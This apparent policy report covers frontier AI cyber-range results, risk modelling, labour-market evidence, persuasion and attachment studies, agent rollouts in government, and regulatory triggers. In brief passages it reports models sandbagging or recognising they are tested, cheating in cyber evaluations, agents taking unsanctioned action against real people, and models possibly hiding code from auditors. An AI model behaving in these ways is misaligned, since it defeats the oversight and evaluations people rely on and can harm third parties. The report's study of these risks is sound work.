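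One cyber range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished the range in two of ten attempts. AISI later recorded six completions in ten attempts.

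Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate between 7% and 65%, and six with a true rate between 26% and 88%. The average number of steps completed is a better early indicator, as it was in the biology trial, because it can rise long before any attempt succeeds.

AISI spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the range's defences. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the first three models tested on it. The run counts come from Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), and the typical times and costs come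 from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Finished runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released all three models between July and November 2026, so its models went from never solving the range to always solving it within a few months. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute now thinks models could become able to solve new ranges before its staff finish building them.

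### What success on Zero Energy means

AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. That is reasonable as a description of the models' ability, since they might do better with more computation or a skilled person's help. But real attacks might succeed less often than those in the test, because several conditions made the test easier than reality.

| Condition | What it means for real attacks |
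|---|---|
| Automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms | The result overstates success against a network that someone is watching |
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | It overstates what an ordinary customer could do |
| An error in the setup gave the models access to internal systems from the start | It is weak evidence about breaking in from outside |
| A small network with no real users, old systems or cloud services | The effect could go either way |
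| No human help and a limited budget | It understates what a skilled attacker could do with the model |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to correct the setup error and test models from both outside and inside the network. The lack of defenders matters more than the setup error, because a model that tries many things over 15 hours may set off alarms, and in this test nobody would have stopped it. The NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

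On other tests, models still have room to improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' security risks, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges Irregular rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the top difficulty level. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty may be a poor way to predict what AI will be able to do next.

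### A simple risk model

To turn test results into an estimate of harm, analysts can multiply the number of attempted attacks by the share that succeed and by the damage from each success. Here is an invented example for a country's hospitals and utilities:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Yearly loss when only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | £10 million to £40 million |
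| Share that succeed | 1% | 2% | 4% | £10 million to £40 million |
| Damage per success | £0.2 million | £2 million | £20 million | £2 million to £200 million |

The middle values give ten successful attacks and a loss of £20 million. Using all the low values gives a loss of £0.5 million, and using all the high values gives £800 million, but the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the estimates err independently and are equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor, the 90% range for the loss is about £1.6 million to £244 million.

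Damage per success accounts for about 85% of the uncertainty. Even if a perfect test showed that the success rate was exactly 2%, the range would only narrow to between £1.8 million and £221 million. A ministry using this model should fund research into insurers' records and the costs of past hospital failures before it buys another capability test.

It should also use the average loss, not just the middle estimate, when deciding how much protection is worth buying. Under these assumptions, the average is about £64 million, more than three times the middle estimate, because the worst outcomes are so much larger than the others.

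Different inputs matter when estimating how much AI increases the loss. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attempts by 2 to 10 and the success rate by 1 to 1.5, but leaves the damage per success unchanged. The loss then grows by a factor of 2 to 15, whatever the damage per success is. Nearly all the uncertainty about the increase comes from the number of attempts, which no capability test measures directly. At a few hundred dollars a run, though, cost would do little to limit attempts.

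The three inputs can also affect one another. Attackers who learn that a method works will use it more often. If one flaw lets them into ten hospitals at once, the damage may be more than ten times that of a single attack, because the hospitals can't take one another's patients.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine much more detailed risk models. To estimate their inputs, the researchers used a Delphi survey of human experts and had language models play the part of experts. Both groups estimated how AI with a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks would change each part of an attack. The results indicate that AI makes attacks faster and more effective, and lets attackers reach more targets, though how it does so varies between the risk models.

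This method lets analysts update the estimate when a new model's scores arrive. But once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, the estimated risk stops rising even if the real risk doesn't. Linking a score to a real attack also requires judgement, and simulated experts built on similar language models may share the same mistakes. The researchers compare their work with the move to numerical risk assessment in nuclear power, but nuclear engineers have decades of records of pump and valve failures. AI analysts have no comparable records yet, so their models are more useful for comparing measures and finding the weakest input than for predicting how many attacks will occur.

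### Why tests can understate a danger

Testers usually limit how much computation a model may use, and AISI has shown that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a criminal group with more money or patience might get further than the testers did. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but that doesn't rule out success with a larger budget or a different setup than AISI used.

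A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting it. To sandbag only during tests, a model would have to recognise when it is being tested, which may not be difficult. When AISI ran an AI agent in a closed environment on its research platform, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history. Testers therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of them, although this case doesn't show that the agent behaved differently because of what it learned. They should compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use.

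AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating can push results the other way. Testing can also cause harm. In one of AISI's routine evaluations, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute ran Zero Energy with no internet connection, and securing the range took part of the five months.

### Attackers, defenders and open models

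A safeguard that works today may fail once attackers have studied it, so a test of safeguards is out of date as soon as someone finds a new way round them, even if the model hasn't changed. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that gets round the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. The institute told the prime minister in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times).

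Developers of open-weight models can't rely on monitoring users or blocking accounts. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which AISI found worked well for a type of biological model, but users could undo some of the protection with further training. In mid-2026, AISI measured open-weight models as four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, anyone might be able to download a model that hacks about as well as GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that past gaps don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

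Defenders improve as well, which can make a risk estimate too high. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the British government has used frontier AI to search its own code, and a pilot found hundreds of possible problems. Fixes protect only the organisations that install them. A hospital with an old scanner that nobody can update gains nothing from them, and may become a more attractive target as others improve.

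Publishing exactly how a model succeeded may help the next attacker, so researchers leave out details that outside experts would need to check the result. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of specialists to assess the risks of publication before they released their trial. Governments could do the same for cyber tests, and could also let a few outside experts with security clearance read the full records and publish their opinion of the conclusions.

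### What attackers have done so far

The attacks observed in 2026 look less advanced than AISI's tests. In the year to the end of August, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* notes that the agency saw no use of AI in real attacks that made a new class of attack possible. Most successful attackers still relied on familiar weaknesses, such as uninstalled updates.

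On 3 November British officials said that AI was finding many more flaws, but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting those flaws. Three weeks later the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities an ordinary attacker lacked. AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the risk model, this is mainly an increase in the number of attempts.

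On 30 November Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That means November's number was more than six times the earlier monthly average. He gave no count, so there could have been four attacks in November and three in the previous six months, or 400 and 300. Investigators may also have become quicker to look for AI after the agency's warning a week earlier. Without the total number of attacks, nobody can tell whether attackers became more active or just switched to AI tools.

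It can also be unclear whether a particular attack should be counted. In late November an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that this was the government's assessment while the investigation continued, and that the government had not identified the AI tools involved.

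The tests and the attacks probably differ because most criminals don't have access to the best models with safeguards removed, and don't need them while so many networks have old weaknesses. That gives defenders some time to install updates and replace old systems, which can reduce today's attacks, but Zero Energy suggests that this may not be enough against attackers with next year's open models. The NCSC has advised organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

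The agency has also forecast that criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. British intelligence analysts normally use that phrase for a chance of 80% to 90%. To check the forecast, the agency would have to decide now what makes malware "AI-powered" and whether "by 2028" includes that year. It could then publish monthly the number of attacks that meet the definition, the evidence of AI's role in them and the total number of attacks it examined.

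## Studying effects on work and society before they are visible

AI's effects on hiring are harder to trace than its use in a cyberattack, where investigators can search the network for signs of it. When a company hires two trainees instead of four, nobody investigates, and even the manager may not know how much AI influenced the decision. By the time such changes appear in national statistics, several other explanations usually fit the figures too.

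### From capability to jobs

The best-known forecast of automation's effect on work is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk. They first asked a group of machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over completely. They then trained an algorithm on the answers and nine features of each job, such as its need for finger dexterity, originality or persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

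Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs it might become technically possible to automate, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They said they were not predicting how many jobs would disappear, but many people who quoted the figure treated it as that prediction. US payroll employment then grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. The algorithm gave a 94% probability that the work of accountants and auditors could be automated, and their number rose from about 1.2 million to more than 1.4 million in the following decade.

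The figure also depended on treating everyone in an occupation as if they did the same tasks. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used a survey of what individual workers do and estimated that only 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

Even a correct forecast of what AI will be able to do leaves out most of what determines its effects on society. Suppose AI becomes able to do 40% of the work in translation agencies. After five years, agencies employing half the industry's staff have adopted it, but they use it for only half of what it could do because courts require a human signature on some documents and some clients insist on a human translator. AI then does 10% of the industry's work (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50). If lower prices lead customers to order 11% more, the agencies need as many people as before (0.90 × 1.11 ≈ 1). If customers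 order only 3% more, the agencies need about 7% fewer people. They may also start selling new services that no list of today's tasks includes, such as checking machine translations for hospitals.

Adoption is easier to measure than most of these steps, but the figures are still rough. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows fourfold over the same period. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* gives an earlier Census figure of 3.7% for September 2023. However, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the bureau changed its question in November 2025, so the rise from 3.7% to 22% combines real growth with a change of wording. The figures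 also count a firm as a user whether one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or agents do half the firm's work.

### The gap among young workers

Payroll records can reveal a change in hiring sooner than most official statistics. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up the work. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

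Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them, so a ministry that watched only layoffs would have missed the change.

It is much less clear how much of the gap AI caused. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to nine points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves eight, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether to adjust for education is a matter of judgement. The adjustment removes a distortion if disrupted schooling during the pandemic made recent graduates less employable, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces knowledge that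 people learn at university.

ADP's customers also differ from the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2.2 points, an estimate consistent with no gap.

### The remote-work explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. A manager can't easily supervise or teach a trainee who works from home, so an experienced recruit becomes more attractive. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs exposed to AI, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings of occupations.

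Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI exposure alone, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Remote work alone predicted a similar fall. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often undetectable.

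The timing suggests that AI did not start the fall in junior hiring. The economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. Few firms were using AI even a year later. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) describes a separate study by Joshua Mask, which found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work and no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

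But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The two teams use different data and define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by position. The gap in the ADP data also kept widening through mid-2026, long after the sudden move to remote work. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they can't rule out a larger effect from the agents that firms have adopted since.

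Unemployment figures show less of an effect than the payroll data. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US graduates. *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (Conversable Economist, 2026) puts the rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 at a little over 5%. This is consistent with the payroll data, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop is not unemployed. *Class of 2026* (Economic Policy Institute) reports that unemployment has risen among young people without degrees too, although they are less exposed to AI, which suggests that the job market is weaker more generally.

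Hiring of young people in office jobs exposed to AI has probably weakened relative to other jobs, but nobody has shown that AI is the main cause. A labour ministry needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. If the cause is remote work, firms can fix much of the problem by bringing trainees into the office and supervising them better. If AI has taken over the tasks that trainees used to learn on, the ministry may have to help pay for another way to train them. The economist Jed Kolko, quoted by Good Morning America, called the research "collectively inconclusive" and said it had limited predictive value, since the jobs at risk will change as the technology does.

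### More code, few more releases

AI can increase the amount of work people do much more than it increases what customers get. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier.

| Measure | After adopting AI tools |
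|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but only the commits figure includes agents that work unattended. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study didn't estimate these agents' effect on releases because they can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

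Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who review, test and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with two equally important stages, code C and human review H, output is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amounts of code and review both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by a thousand raises output by only 26%, because the same number of reviewers have to check it.

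More releases also didn't mean more use. The number of new apps rose on three of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues studied and barely changed on the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves, where AI could have helped more. Still, a finance ministry that used lines of code to forecast growth or tax revenue would have been badly wrong. It should also track finished products and sales, and watch for tools that speed up review, which could raise output quickly.

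### Persuasion in the laboratory and at elections

In June 2026, researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford published a test of AI's ability to persuade, which they later extended. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

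| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

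The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

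In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. AI can therefore change what people do with small sums of money, at least within minutes of a conversation.

But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

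Elections present further obstacles to persuasion. Participants in the political and fundraising conversations were paid, and they typically talked for 10 to 14 minutes. Most voters won't give a campaign that much attention, and they also hear from its opponents. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on voters' choices. People's views of candidates may also be harder to change than their views on a single policy. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved Donald Trump's supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a model arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters less than two points towards him.

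Suppose a country has 20 million voters and a campaign gets 2% of them, or 400,000 people, to finish a long conversation with its AI. If 2% of those people vote differently as a result, 8,000 votes change. That could decide a very close election but few others, and a rival with the same AI could cancel out much of the effect.

General-purpose chatbots may affect elections more than campaign bots do, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to them each week. A small political bias in one of them could reach far more voters, more often, and would benefit whoever controls the model. An electoral commission could test the most popular chatbots for such a bias every month, and regularly ask a sample of voters how often they discuss politics with one. It would have to start well before an election to know the normal levels of both.

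### Attachment to chatbots

People can come to depend on a chatbot they find comforting. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a third of people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a text chatbot or one with either of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with others. But participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

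*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Over a month, people enjoyed the conversations less but showed growing signs of attachment, and the researchers found no clear benefit to their mental or social health. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is better evidence that a developer's design choices affect attachment.

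A month-long trial is too short to show what years of use do, and a trial with 981 people can easily miss rare harm. If one user in a thousand becomes seriously dependent on a companion chatbot, there is a 37% chance that the trial includes no such person. At that rate, ten million users would include 10,000 of them. Regular surveys that follow the same people for years would show more, especially if they began before those people started using the chatbots.

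China has regulated without waiting for such studies. Its rules on services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, months before its proposals on emotional dependence on robots. A draft from December 2025 would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours, look for signs of dependence, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reported that the two companies would withdraw some of these services. Because the withdrawal date is known, researchers who had surveyed heavy users in June could measure its effects by surveying them again in the autumn and comparing them with users of similar services that stayed available.

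### Trying agents in a benefits office

A government has more control over the AI it introduces itself, so it can arrange to find out what that AI does. Suppose a ministry wants agents to help 60 offices process disability claims. An agent would read each claim, request missing documents and draft a decision for a caseworker to approve.

Before any office gets an agent, the ministry records a baseline, ideally for a full year because claims vary with the seasons. It measures how long claims take, how many people give up, and how staff divide their time between tasks. Experienced reviewers also decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the original decision, to find out how many refusals are wrong. Counting successful appeals would be easier but less reliable, because some people are too ill to appeal.

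The ministry also names the groups it expects the agents to affect first. Among claimants, these might be people without internet access and people whose condition changes from day to day. Among staff, they are probably trainees who do routine work. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms whether they would use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee. Each manager read about either standard tasks or tasks that need judgement, assigned at random. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI for the tasks that need judgement. These answers are intentions, but they suggest that the ministry should look at what its trainees do as well as how many it employs.

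Naming the groups early affects how many cases the reviewers need. They need about 3,000 cases with agents and 3,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong refusals from 9% to 7%. They need more if cases from the same office tend to be alike, for instance because one manager trained all the staff. If 5% of claimants have no internet access, only about 150 of every 3,000 cases will come from that group, so the ministry has to sample it more heavily.

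The ministry then introduces the agents in stages, using a lottery to assign 20 offices to start in January, 20 in May and 20 in September. Until September, the offices still waiting show what would have happened without agents. If managers could volunteer instead, the best-run offices might go first and make the agents seem more effective than they are. Every office eventually gets agents, which makes the lottery easier to defend. But slow effects, such as caseworkers losing the skill to spot a bad draft, may appear only after the last offices have started, so the ministry should keep a few offices waiting longer. It should also record every change of model, or it may end up comparing two different products.

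Before January, the ministry publishes its indicators and explains how it will calculate them. If it tested 20 independent indicators and the agents had no effect, it would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold. A fixed list also prevents confusion when a measure changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a 13% decline for young workers, using data to July 2025, and later switched to the simpler measure that gives 19%. They explain the switch, but a minister who saw only the two headline figures would think the gap had widened by six percentage points. By the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points.

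Registering predictions also makes mistakes visible. Rost and Stephany registered a prediction that managers would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced staff. The managers instead expected AI to reduce that hiring, though by less than their hiring of juniors.

Finally, the contract with the supplier has to give the ministry the agents' logs and let outside researchers use them under privacy rules, because the supplier has little reason to agree to this after signing. Liu suggests tracking how late such data arrive and what share of deployments they cover. If 40 of the 60 offices report and the other 20 don't because they are too overwhelmed to fill in the forms, the reported average will look better than the true one.

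### When nobody took a baseline

Now suppose the ministry skips the lottery and lets offices volunteer, and a stricter benefits law takes effect the same month:

| Offices | Wrong refusals before | Wrong refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| With agents | 4% | 7% |
| Without agents | 6% | 9% |

If nobody had measured the "before" column, the offices with agents would appear to do better by two percentage points, and the supplier could claim that its product prevents mistakes. A newspaper with both figures for the offices with agents, but none for the others, could report that agents nearly doubled the error rate. With all four numbers, analysts can see that wrong refusals rose by three points in both sets of offices. If the two sets would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the agents probably made no difference.

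The dispute over young workers has a partly similar cause. The Census Bureau asked firms about AI in its Annual Business Survey from 2018, but its more frequent survey, the source of the 3.7% figure, has results only from September 2023 onward, ten months after ChatGPT's release. Many researchers have relied instead on exposure scores, which measure what AI could do in an occupation, not what employers do with it. These scores overlap so much with remote work that researchers haven't settled the dispute even with hundreds of millions of job records.

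A ministry can sometimes rebuild part of a missing baseline. If it kept old case files, reviewers could assess a mix of cases from before and after it started using the agents, without knowing which were which. But it can't recover how caseworkers used to spend their days, or how many people gave up before filing a claim.

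## Deciding when a forecast justifies action

A ministry with good baselines and forecasts still has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. If it leaves that decision until a worrying result arrives, the people who would pay for the response have a strong reason to dispute the result. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a stated action or review. Setting one lets the ministry have most of that argument before the result arrives.

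### Writing a trigger

Suppose the British government worries that criminals will soon be able to download a model that can attack hospitals by itself. It could adopt this invented trigger:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Runs in which an open-weight model takes over AISI's hardest simulated network |
| Threshold | At least three of ten runs, and then at least three of a second ten |
| Who declares it | AISI's research director, in public, within five working days |
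| What follows | The health department pays for round-the-clock monitoring of hospital networks, starting within 30 days |
| When it lapses | After 12 months, unless the minister renews it and publishes the reasons |

The second set of runs makes it less likely that a model passes by luck. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would succeed in at least three of ten runs about 7% of the time, but it would do so in both sets only about 0.5% of the time. A model that succeeds half the time would pass both sets 89% of the time.

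AISI declares the result because the health department, which has to pay for the monitoring, would be tempted to call it inconclusive. This wording also requires AISI to show that a model can take over the network before monitoring starts. A more cautious version would start the monitoring whenever AISI couldn't rule that out, for instance because it hadn't had time to test a new model.

### Triggers in use and on paper

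Existing and proposed triggers differ a great deal in who declares them and in how much happens next:

| Trigger | Condition | Who declares it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training takes more than 10^25 operations | The developer notifies the Commission, which can also designate smaller models | Duties to test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | A model can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal | OpenAI | Safeguards during development as well as at release |
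| Anthropic's pledge, until February 2026 | The company's safeguards fall behind its models' abilities | Anthropic | A pause |
| Reassessment triggers for planners | Agents complete software projects of several weeks alone, or AI substantially automates over half of AI research | The officials who use the plans | A review of plans that assume slow progress |
| Regulation by insider forecast | The forecast probability of a disaster passes a set limit | A government agency or its contractor | A pause and a human audit |

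The EU's training-compute threshold is the easiest to check, and a developer can usually tell before training starts whether its model will cross it. But the threshold doesn't account for what people add to a model after training. Goemans and colleagues describe a small open-weight model that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers had it generate many answers and combine them. Better software around a model, or access to secret data on software flaws, can also add abilities that its developer never saw. Most of Goemans's group work at Google DeepMind, whose models such thresholds cover, but GPT-5 supports their point because it probably took less training compute than its weaker predecessor. High training compute is therefore a better reason to examine a model closely than to ban it.

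OpenAI defines its Critical level, tests its own models against it and chooses the response. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach that level, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September, so by acting before confirmation it had started the stricter controls more than three weeks earlier. Two days after the confirmation, it began releasing a version of the model that refuses advanced requests about hacking. That may have been a reasonable response, but it shows that a Critical rating doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release.

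A company can also withdraw its own trigger. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this is serious, since pausing could let a less careful company take the lead. In November Anthropic still delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. But a government can't plan around pauses that depend on what a company thinks at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now says that only a law can make every developer comply.

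The triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose lead only to a review. Because an unnecessary review does little harm, officials can start one on weaker evidence. They still need to specify what success rate counts. On OpenAI's own research tasks, agents succeeded half the time on tasks about eight times as long as those on which they succeeded 80% of the time. Agents could therefore meet the "several weeks" condition at a 50% success rate long before they met it at 80%.

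### Regulating on forecasts

Abaluck objects to triggers based on demonstrated abilities because a dangerous change may first appear in abilities that nobody measures. Under his proposal, AI forecasting systems would read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each system would separately estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the developer's plans went ahead.

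He specifies one such forecast in full. It assumes that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without extra biological safeguards. The question is whether, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident anywhere in the world will have killed at least a million people, with access to that model as a substantial cause. If the probability passed the limit, the developer would pause. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period. The rule for resuming is a strength because a pause without a condition for ending it can turn into a ban.

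Abaluck doesn't set the limit, saying only that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. He suggests that officials facing several risks might use the largest one as the headline figure. With five independent risks of 2% each, that figure would be 2%, although the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%.

A harder problem is that disasters are too rare to show whether forecasts of a 2% chance are accurate. He would test the forecasting systems on more common events, such as release dates and small security failures, but a system could forecast those well and still misjudge a pandemic. Developers, or their models, might also hide information. He proposes audits and heavy penalties but concedes that nobody can fully prevent models from hiding code.

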